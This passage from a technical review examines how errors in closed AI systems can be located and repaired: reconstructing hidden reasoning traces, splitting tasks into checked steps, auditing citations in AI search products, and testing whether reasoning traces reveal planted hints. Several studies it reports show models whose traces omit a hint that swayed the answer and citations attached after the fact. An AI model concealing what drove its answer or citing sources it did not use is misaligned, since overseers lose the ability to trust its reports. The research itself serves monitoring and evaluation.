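A large difference means that the answer influences the trace throughout, even if the trace never mentions it. The instruction not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the number of words the trace shared with the answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the researchers' scale, but the answer's influence on the trace rose from 47.5 to 52.5. RECAST's decoder prompt contains nearly the same instruction.

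Peng and colleagues lowered the influence score to 33.3 by having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan" or "calculate the ratio", without any values. The outline makes the trace more like reasoning that starts from the question, which is useful for training. But the trace is no better as a record of a particular hidden run, because the model also writes the outline from the question and the answer.

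A developer who wants to check an answer with a second model would do better to have that model solve the problem again without seeing the answer. A critic can then check the second model's steps as a separate argument.

### Testing reconstruction on an open model

A researcher could measure how well reconstruction locates errors by hiding the trace of an open model, whose real steps are available for comparison:

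1. Collect failed runs in which people have marked the first mistake, such as those in TRAVERSE.
2. Hide the steps and have a decoder reconstruct them from the question and the final output.
3. Give the same critic the real steps in one condition and the reconstructed steps in another, and have it locate the first error in each.
4. Compare both locations with the human label, then attempt the repair that each diagnosis calls for.

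The real and reconstructed traces won't have matching step numbers, so the comparison should match errors by their content, such as "the retriever returned the wrong film". The test should also include pairs of runs that failed in different ways but gave the same answer. A decoder that sees only the answer can't tell such runs apart, so its success on other questions would show how often the answer is enough to identify the error.

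The results need a baseline that always guesses the most common error, because that strategy could look accurate. Suppose the critic finds 45% of the errors in the real traces and 30% in the reconstructions. If the baseline also scores 30%, the reconstructions have given the critic no advantage over guessing. Testing the critic on the model's written solution alone would also be useful.

Two studies from 2026 hid open models' reasoning traces and compared reconstructions with the originals, but they measured resemblance rather than error location. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 traces averaging 6,131 tokens. The table shows its results when the decoder received the question and the final answer but no reasoning summary. Overlap is a score out of 100 for how many words or word fragments the original and reconstructed traces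 share.

| Decoder | Average length in tokens | Overlap with the real trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted, without training | 1,040 | 37.6 |
| Trained on traces from a weaker model | 5,434 | 49.0 |
| Trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 itself | 6,021 | 57.1 |

Training made the reconstructions longer and more similar to the originals. But two traces about the same problem will share many words even if they contain different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also observe that their reconstructions usually go straight toward the answer, while real traces can contain backtracking and dead ends. A critic reading a reconstruction would therefore often miss an abandoned approach or a late change of mind.

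Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, tested whether a reconstruction reflects the model that gave the response. Their decoder reconstructed traces for MATH-500 problems from the visible responses of five model families. For each real trace, a judge chose between two reconstructions, one based on the same model's response and one based on another model's response to the same problem. The two responses had to give the same final answer.

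Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the judge, chose the matching reconstruction 60.7% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. GPT-5.6-Luna chose it 56.5% of the time. For MiMo, a model family left out of the decoder's training, the rates were 60.5% and 58.0%. A written response therefore carries some information about the reasoning behind it, beyond the final answer.

The judge considered phrasing and notation as well as the strategy and order of the steps, so some of the advantage may come from recognizing a model's style. Shen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't isolate which cues mattered or show that the decoder recovered the hidden reasoning. Since they already have both sets of traces for MiMo, they could have a critic locate the first error in both traces for each of its wrong answers.

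## Can the steps be moved outside the closed model?

A developer can avoid reconstructing hidden steps by never giving the closed model the whole task. A program outside the model splits the task into steps, makes one request per step, runs the searches itself and checks each result before the next request. Each output is then a visible intermediate step that a critic can read and reject.

Moving the steps outside the model works best when the developer knows them in advance. When the model has to plan the task, it usually does better if it can choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

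### Splitting up the *Ninth Ferry* question

For the question about *The Ninth Ferry*, the program could work like this:

1. Search for the film and check that the document describes one from 1958. If it doesn't, change the query.
2. Give the model that document and ask only for the director's name.
3. Search for the director's place of birth.
4. Give the model the new document and ask for the place of birth, with the sentence that states it.
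5. Have a critic compare the answer with the sentence.

The program would catch the wrong film at step 1 and the misread document at step 5, and in either case it would redo only that step. Each request starts a new conversation, so the restrictions on editing a closed model's history don't matter. The design requires control of the searches, so it won't work with closed products that run their own.

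Some of the model's reasoning may still be hidden within each request. If it answers "Trieste" at step 4, the developer can't see why it confused the two cities, but does know which request failed and which document the model had, and that is enough for a repair. The more work a request contains, the harder it is for the developer to tell where it went wrong.

### A critic for every search

*Critic-R* adds a critic to the searches of Search-R1, the open agent that CRITIC-R1 also corrects. The agent and the retriever stay as they are, and the critic works between them:

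1. The agent writes a query, and the retriever returns a document.
2. The agent reads the document provisionally and writes its next piece of reasoning.
3. The critic reads the question, the query, the document and the new reasoning, and judges whether the agent found what it needed.
4. If not, the critic rewrites the query and the instruction that accompanies it, and the retriever searches again.
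5. Once the critic is satisfied or the limit of two attempts runs out, the latest document joins the agent's history.

The critic changes only the retriever's input, so the retriever can be a black box, but it has to accept a written instruction along with the query. The table shows exact-match percentages for a 14-billion-parameter agent. The critic has 72 billion parameters.

| Question set | No critic, one document per search | Critic, one document per search | No critic, three documents per search |
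| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 41.5 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.7 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| MuSiQue | 18.5 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Bamboogle | 35.2 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| Average | 34.7 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

The critic helped on all four sets, but so did fetching three documents instead of one, which needs no critic and no extra searches. The large gain on Bamboogle amounts to 12 answers, since the set has only 125 questions. On the other three sets, the critic added 2.6 points on average.

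Critic-R depends on the reasoning that the agent writes after reading each document, because the agent tends to mention there that something is missing. To test the effect of this reasoning, the researchers used the critic's verdicts to train a new retriever, once with the reasoning and once without it. Without the reasoning, the average fell from 37.9% to 36.1% with one document per search. With three or five documents, the retriever trained without it did worse than the original retriever. This experiment measures the quality of the training data, so it doesn't show how much the critic's live corrections would suffer without the reasoning.

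Developers can't see that reasoning in a closed model, but they could prompt the model to state in its visible output whether the document answers the query and what is missing. Critic-R doesn't test this. For some errors, such as retrieving a document about a film from the wrong year, the critic wouldn't need the agent's assessment.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme example of moving the steps outside the model is a system called MAKER. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Reasoning models that had to produce the entire solution themselves did well only up to five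 or six disks.

MAKER requests each move separately from GPT-4.1 mini, giving it the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both are signs of faulty reasoning. It keeps requesting responses until one answer leads every other by three votes, then goes on to the next move. MAKER completed the whole run without errors.

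With at least three votes per move, the run took more than 3.1 million requests. Meyerson and colleagues give a formula for the expected cost:

cost ≈ c · s · k / (v · (2p − 1))

Here c is the price of one response, s the number of steps, k the required lead, v the share of responses that the program keeps, and p the probability that a kept response is right. A cheap model with a slightly higher error rate can therefore cost less overall than a more accurate one. The researchers estimated p for several models on a sample of moves before choosing GPT-4.1 mini, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

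### What voting does to the error rate

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of the time, or about 0.004%. Voting on each step changes this dramatically. Suppose the votes are independent and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case because they then count toward a single rival. The right answer wins a step with probability

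p_step = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the whole task succeeds with probability p_stepˢ. For p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the chance of choosing the wrong answer at any step is about one in a million.

| Required lead | 1,000 steps succeed | 1,000,000 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no voting) | 0.004% | Almost never |
| 2 | 90.3% | Almost never |
| 3 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99% |

When the winning answer must lead by three votes, each step takes 3.06 votes on average. MAKER could use the same lead for a million steps because its error rate was far below 1%, closer to one in 1,000 for responses of normal length.

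The steps also have to be small, because long answers rarely match exactly and it takes many more responses for any one answer to build up a lead. In the full version of the formula, putting m steps into one request multiplies the cost by roughly 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At a 1% error rate (p = 0.99), the cost is 2.7 times higher for 100 steps and about 23,000 times higher for 1,000 steps.

### When the votes share a mistake

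The 99.9% figure depends on the votes being independent. Suppose one error in ten is shared, meaning every response to that step contains the same mistake. Then 0.1% of steps fail no matter how many votes the program collects, and a 1,000-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

MAKER's errors were nearly, but not completely, independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, more moves had two wrong votes at the start than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed some of these cases, but move 10,241 still needed 18 rounds of voting.

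In two of the published responses for that move, the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and then made the same illegal move with disk 13. The two responses happened to write the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as different answers, which helped the right answer win. MAKER's format check only made sure that all 20 disks were present. A few lines of code that checked the order of the disks would have rejected both responses. Where a step has exact rules, a program can enforce them without relying on a vote.

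Factual questions have no such rules, and models' errors on them can overlap heavily. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models on deciding how events in prediction markets turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. But the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69, and combining the models raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

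*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), another design that votes on every step, assumes its votes are independent because each request uses a different random seed and temperature. A developer can't always change the temperature of a closed model. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, but that may not help if every request includes the same wrong document.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes replacing vote counting with an auditor that finds the point where several lines of reasoning diverge and compares the evidence for each branch. A well-supported minority answer can then win, but the method requires visible steps, and the auditor has no divergence to examine when all the branches make the same mistake.

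### How finely to split a task

MAKER's results favor the smallest possible steps, but its steps are unusually uniform. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tested ways of dividing a less regular task, working out the value-added tax on sales between countries. The task has five parts: classifying the goods, choosing the jurisdiction, finding the rate, checking for exemptions and deciding whether the buyer or the seller accounts for the tax. Santos divided these parts among one to five model workers and ran each arrangement five times on 40 invented cases.

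Accuracy was 72% with one worker, 77% with five, and 83% with both of the numbers tested in between. Their lead over five workers was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance, so the best number of workers remains uncertain.

Each part of the task produced its own record, so Santos could identify the first part to go wrong. Errors tended to start at the choice of jurisdiction with wide assignments, but at the last decision, which has to combine all the others, with five workers. Splitting a task can therefore move the errors to the step that combines the results.

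Santos also inserted a false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and most in the finely split ones. A worker that receives only a short record probably has little chance of detecting a conflict with the original invoice. The checks between steps therefore need to test a record's content as well as its format.

More requests also cost more, and they don't always improve accuracy much. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Refine, best-of-N selection and debate on five open-weight models. The best average gain on any of three benchmarks was 4.6 points over a single request with an optimized prompt, and the methods used roughly two to four times as many tokens as a plain request. The gains depended strongly on the model. These methods work on whole answers and don't split the task, so a developer would have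 to measure the benefit of splitting separately.

### When nobody has written the plan

The prompt gave GPT-4.1 mini a method for solving the Towers of Hanoi: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the turns between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Cognizant's own account of MAKER, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

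In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model itself decide, by voting, how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every tested pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This would be harder to do for open-ended research, because two good plans rarely match word for word and the program would need a way to check whether they are equivalent.

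For many business tasks, a person can write the plan. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed workflows for 19 tasks with a ReAct agent that had the same tools but chose its own steps. All the systems used DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives their scores out of 1.

| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct agent | One request, no tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
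| Financial questions (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Questions about a small table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The fixed workflows beat the ReAct agent on 12 tasks and lost on seven. They cost less than half as much, at $0.70 per 100 questions versus $1.66. However, the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning the workflows, while the ReAct agent used a default prompt. On the small table, splitting the task was a mistake, since a single request did far better than either alternative.

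A model can also write the workflow. On eight of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro revised workflows over several trials, and the best configuration raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.76. This gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers scored each workflow on the same questions they used to select the best version. For some tasks, the resulting workflow was ordinary code that never called a language model.

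### What a strong model loses by planning ahead

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with stronger models on 650 business procedures involving software such as Slack and Salesforce. In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow before seeing the specific input, and the workflow then ran without further model calls. In the other, the model chose one tool call at a time and saw each result before choosing the next.

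Choosing one call at a time was more accurate for every model. The gap was 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, the last two with reasoning turned on. But this method made 23.2 times as many model calls on average across three models.

Much of the gap seems to come from badly written workflows rather than from being unable to change course. Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after seeing how they ran. In the three models analyzed in detail, 92.6% of the improvement came from workflows that were invalid at first, for example because a tool call referred to the wrong earlier result. A program could have detected all of these faults before the workflows ran, and error messages from such a check alone recovered about three quarters of the improvement.

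The workflows in AgentOrch also contained no model calls, whereas the program for *The Ninth Ferry* has the model read each document. AgentOrch may therefore overstate what a closed model would lose under that kind of program.

A developer who runs the tools can also let the model plan freely and still record its tool calls, but this record is harder to check than the output of a fixed plan. With a fixed plan, the program can check that step 2 returns a name that appears in the document. When the model plans freely, a critic has to work out what each search was for before it can judge the result. The developer could still add a few fixed checks, such as rejecting any document about a film from the wrong year.

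## What can be checked when a search system shows only citations?

Some closed products search the web, read the pages they find, and return an answer with links. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are a widely used example. The user can see the answer and open the cited pages, but can't see the search queries or the pages the system read but didn't cite.

A reader can find and correct many false claims using only the answer's text and links, but usually can't work out why the search went wrong, because different failures can produce the same text and links.

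### Four failures seen from outside

The table shows how Doctor-RAG's four types of error might look in an answer about *The Ninth Ferry*. In the search error, the model never looks up the film and wrongly treats Tomas Breen as its director.

| Failure | Answer | Linked article | What the article says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | "Szeged, Hungary" instead of "Szeged" | Ilse Varga | Varga was born in Szeged |
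| Reasoning | "Trieste" | Ilse Varga | Varga was born in Szeged |
| Retriever | "Trieste" | Tomas Breen | Breen was born in Trieste |
| Search | "Trieste" | Tomas Breen | Breen was born in Trieste |

Anyone who knows the right answer can recognize the format error. The reasoning error is also visible, since the linked article contradicts the answer. The retriever and search errors look identical to a user who sees only citations. Jiao and colleagues separate them by checking whether the query was sound, which that user can't do.

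A reasoning error can also look like a failed search, because a user sees only the documents that the system cites. If the system retrieved the right article, on Varga, but cited the one on Breen instead, the user could not tell that it had found the right one.

### What each probe can show

A user can test a suspicious answer in several ways, each of which leaves something unclear.

| Probe | Result | Likely explanation | What remains unclear |
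| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the cited page | It contradicts the claim | The model misread the page | Whether the model used that page at all |
| Open the cited page | It is about the wrong person or film | The search went wrong | Whether the query or the retriever was at fault |
| Search again for each claim | Reliable pages contradict the claim | The claim is false | Why the system didn't use those pages |
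| Supply the right document | The answer becomes correct | The document was missing before | Whether the model had misread it by chance |
| Supply the right document | The answer stays wrong | The model misreads or ignores the document | Whether the original search had found it |
| Reword the question | The answer changes | The first wording misled the search | Whether the answer would have changed anyway |

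Supplying a document helps distinguish a bad search from a misreading only if reading errors tend to repeat. Suppose the model misreads any document 10% of the time, at random. Given the article on Varga, it answers correctly 90% of the time whichever error caused the first failure, so a correct answer doesn't help identify the cause. But if the first failure was a misreading of an article that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, it answers correctly only 20% of the time when given that article again, so a correct answer is 4.5 times as likely after a bad search as after a misreading.

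The user should also repeat the original question without the article. If the system answers "Trieste" ten times without the article and "Szeged" ten times with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The result still wouldn't distinguish a retriever error from a search error, because either error would leave the article out.

A new search can show what is true, but it doesn't recreate the original search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that nearly 30% of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same query. So a user who easily finds the article on Varga can't conclude that the system's own search would have returned it.

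### Missing and invented links

Some answers have no citations to check. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026. No citations appeared in 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.6% of Gemini's and 95.8% of Perplexity's. These shares may depend heavily on the queries and on how the researchers accessed each product.

Other links don't open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents (systems that search repeatedly and write long reports). When a link failed, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. A copy meant that the page had once existed. If they found none, they counted the link as invented.

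Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13.3% of 11,309. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

Checking whether a failed link has an archived copy gives an outsider a little evidence about the search itself. A link to a page that no longer exists suggests that the system used an outdated index, while an invented link suggests that the model wrote the address itself. None of the failed links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy, but each model had only about 18 to 35 failed links.

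Broken links are fairly easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave newer models a link-checking tool, the share of links confirmed broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

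### How often cited pages support the claims

Two audits of Google's Overviews in 2026 reached very different estimates. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sports. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations.

| | Trending searches | Health questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches made | 55,393 | 3,611 |
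| Overviews returned | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| Claims or statements checked | 98,020 | 12,175 |
| Evidence for each one | All readable pages cited in the Overview | The pages cited for that statement |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | About 43% |

The health questions were longer and harder, and the test had stricter rules about which page had to support a statement. The estimate of 43% is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 31% to 55%. An automated classifier rejected 52.9% of the statements, but it rejected more than human reviewers did, so the researchers corrected for its errors to arrive at 43%.

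Of the claims in the trending searches, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, 1.4% had conflicting sources and 7.0% had no support in the text that the researchers could read. The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't read YouTube, Facebook and other social media pages, which Google often cites. One Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although according to a cited page the spacecraft would only loop around it. A critic could catch this mistake without seeing inside the model.

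An answer can be inaccurate even if its sources support its statements. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the health Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between these grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations.

The researchers offer three explanations: the web pages may be outdated or lack medical consensus, the model may answer mostly from memory, or the system may write an answer first and then look for matching pages. They can't tell which is right from outside the system. There may also be a relationship that the measurements failed to detect. Most accuracy points were lost for missing content, which checking citations can't reveal, and classifier errors would weaken any correlation.

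Research agents have similar problems. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recorded which sources each statement cited and which of the listed sources supported it. Comparing the two records shows whether a statement cites the wrong source or has no support in any listed source. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. The share of unsupported statements reached 74.6% for You.com's research agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The model that judged support agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the extreme figures should be treated with caution.

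Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines on news in 2025. The engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026).

### Tracing citation errors inside open systems

Open research systems show how much someone who sees only the citations misses. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three systems that divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator puts the report together.

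Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with its own input. If the input didn't support a sentence, the agent had invented at least part of it. If the input supported the sentence but the necessary citations were missing, the agent had made a citation mistake. The automated checks matched human judgments on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were inventions and the rest were citation mistakes. A reader can't tell the two apart, because in both cases the links don't support the sentence. But an invention may need to be removed, while a citation mistake may need only a better link. A new search can help decide which repair to make, though it can't identify the agent responsible.

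Access to the agents also let the researchers fix part of the cause. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. After these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

A cited page can support a claim even if the model didn't use the page to write it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the document was also among those retrieved and helped cause the model to make the statement. If a model answered from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cited any document that agrees, the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

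To test for this, researchers added a few words from a statement in an answer by Command R+, a model designed for RAG, to a document that the model hadn't cited for that statement, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

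Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the inserted words. Documents that the model had already cited for something else appeared among its citations in every control run. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the inserted words.

The control does not account for the result for uncited documents. Qwen moved its citation to the altered document for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a set of web documents. In one case, the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then cited the cartoon for Ledger's role in *The Dark Knight*, although the article on Ledger was still available.

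This shows that matching words can attract a citation. It doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory, because the inserted words also make the altered document look more like real evidence. Search-R1 and two other agents trained to find correct answers did no better than the original Qwen model. The test would probably have detected a difference of 7 percentage points or more.

A developer who supplies the documents can test more directly whether the model relies on them by changing the fact in question. If the developer edits an article to say that Varga was born in Graz, and the answer changes from "Szeged" to "Graz", the model used the article. Users of a closed search product can't do this because they don't control the pages it reads.

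A critic can correct a false claim without faithful citations, but it needs them to infer the cause of the error. A link to the 1994 film would suggest that the retriever returned the wrong article. If the system added the link after writing the answer, the error could have come from the model's memory instead.

### Correcting an answer with a new search

RARR, a method from 2022, corrects finished text without needing to know how the model wrote it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used Google Search and the language model PaLM in these steps:

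1. The model writes questions that cover the claims in the text.
2. The system searches for each question and selects the most relevant excerpt.
3. The model compares the excerpt's answer to the question with the answer implied by the text.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the text, changing as little as possible.
5. The system attaches up to five excerpts as evidence.

On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of sentences fully supported by the attached evidence from 35.4% to 43.4%. It preserved the original intent of 90% of the passages. Short answers extracted from the revised passages were about 5% more accurate.

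The wording of a search can affect which sources it finds. One passage stated that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found a page that repeated it, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article naming South Carolina. A critic checking *The Ninth Ferry* should likewise search for the director's birthplace without including "Trieste".

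RARR did worse on text that contained a chain of reasoning. In one passage, the reasoning was that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but didn't change the conclusion. Across these passages, revision slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers. After changing a claim, an editor therefore has to recheck any later claims that depend on it, which is possible only if the answer shows the connection.

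*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) continues this line of work with a method called FIDES, which it compares with RARR.

### Checking long reports

SAFE, a 2024 method, checks claims without editing them. It splits a response into individual facts, runs several Google searches for each, and checks whether the search excerpts support that fact. This suits simple facts, but a claim in a research report may depend on details spread across several documents.

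*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough checker for such reports. It reads the whole report to interpret the claim, then searches broadly and summarizes the documents it finds. It then queries each document with detailed questions and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient.

DeepFact's checker was right on 83.4% of 621 claims from 15 reports, and SAFE was right on 55.9%, with both using GPT-4.1. SAFE accepted only 40.6% of the supported claims, so an editor that followed its verdicts would often remove sound material. The comparison may favor DeepFact because earlier versions of its checker proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels, though human experts had to approve them.

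Specialists with PhD-level knowledge also found the task hard. Working alone, they correctly judged 60.8% of a set of claims with known answers. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

Thorough checking is expensive. DeepFact's checker cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

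Other recent systems also search beyond the report's own links. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) does so because many claims have no citation and a cited page can be wrong. *DailyReport* (2026) checks each claim against both new search results and the cited pages. It also measures agreement with the cited pages separately, and the two results together suggest what to repair.

| | Cited page supports the claim | Cited page doesn't support it |
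| --- | --- | --- |
| New search confirms the claim | No repair needed | Replace the link |
| New search contradicts the claim | Replace the claim and the source | Replace the claim and find a source |

A checker could approve a wrong answer if it tests the wrong claim. "Tomas Breen was born in Trieste" is true, and the cited page supports it. But Breen did not direct the 1958 film *The Ninth Ferry*, and the answer may never state that he did. If the answer is just "The director was born in Trieste", the checker should expand it to "The director of the 1958 film *The Ninth Ferry* was born in Trieste" and test that claim.

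### Which repairs remain possible

Without access to the search, a critic can repair the text but has little control over how the system produces it.

| Repair | Possible from outside? |
| --- | --- |
| Replace a false claim or a bad link | Yes, with evidence from a new search |
| Supply a missing document | Yes, if the product accepts documents |
| Change what the system searches for | Only indirectly, by rewording the question |
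| Correct the query that failed | No |
| Keep the sound steps and redo the rest | No |

Rewording the question to exclude the 1994 film might lead to a better search, but the system still writes its own queries. Supplying the article on Varga would probably get one user the right city, but the next person to ask could still get "Trieste", because the retriever and the way the system writes its queries have not changed.

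*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every important claim to specific evidence, because outsiders often can't audit afterward how an agent selected its evidence. Such links would make false claims easier to find.

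## Does a reasoning trace show how the answer was reached?

The steps in a reasoning trace may appear to have led to the answer when something else produced it, just as a citation can support a claim without having led the model to it. A critic with access to a closed model's hidden trace might therefore correct a step that didn't cause the mistake.

In tests, reasoning traces often leave out something that influenced the answer, and deleting a step often doesn't change the answer. Traces can still be useful for correction, because a critic only has to find a false step whose correction leads to the right answer.

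### Planting a hint

Nobody can compare a trace directly with the reasoning inside the model, so researchers change the input and see whether the trace reflects the change. The most common test uses a planted hint:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If its answer switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
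4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects.

Written hints changed 10,276 answers to the suggested option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

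DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

Some of the switched answers may have been unrelated to the hint, because any change to a prompt can change an answer. The experiment has no control in which the added sentence is irrelevant. This matters most for the weakest hint, a statement that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, which switched only 650 answers in 5,976 runs. If 3% of the runs would have switched to the same option after any change in wording, about 180 of the 650 switches would not be due to the hint, and there would be no influence to report in their traces.

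### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The measured rate also depends on the classifier used to detect acknowledgments. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. Keyword rules found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the rules had missed raised the rate to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgment in 69.7%.

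| What the hint says about the wrong option | Cases | Rules and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
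| Someone found it in the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword rules accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on it. A trace can mention the professor and then give a separate argument for the same option. The rules and panel accepted 883 traces about the professor that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that it accepted.

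The difference in strictness doesn't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4 was the more lenient judge for the tag attached to the question. The panel also saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and half of one model's traces were longer than 3,800 tokens. The panel could easily have missed an acknowledgment near the end.

The choice of classifier can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the rules and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young didn't check the classifiers against human labels, so the results don't show which ranking is better. A developer choosing a model for its faithful traces would need to compare rates from the same classifier, preferably one that tests for reliance.

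### What the answer leaves out

When models follow a hint, they reveal less about it in the visible answer than in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used keyword rules to search the trace and the answer separately in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
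| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

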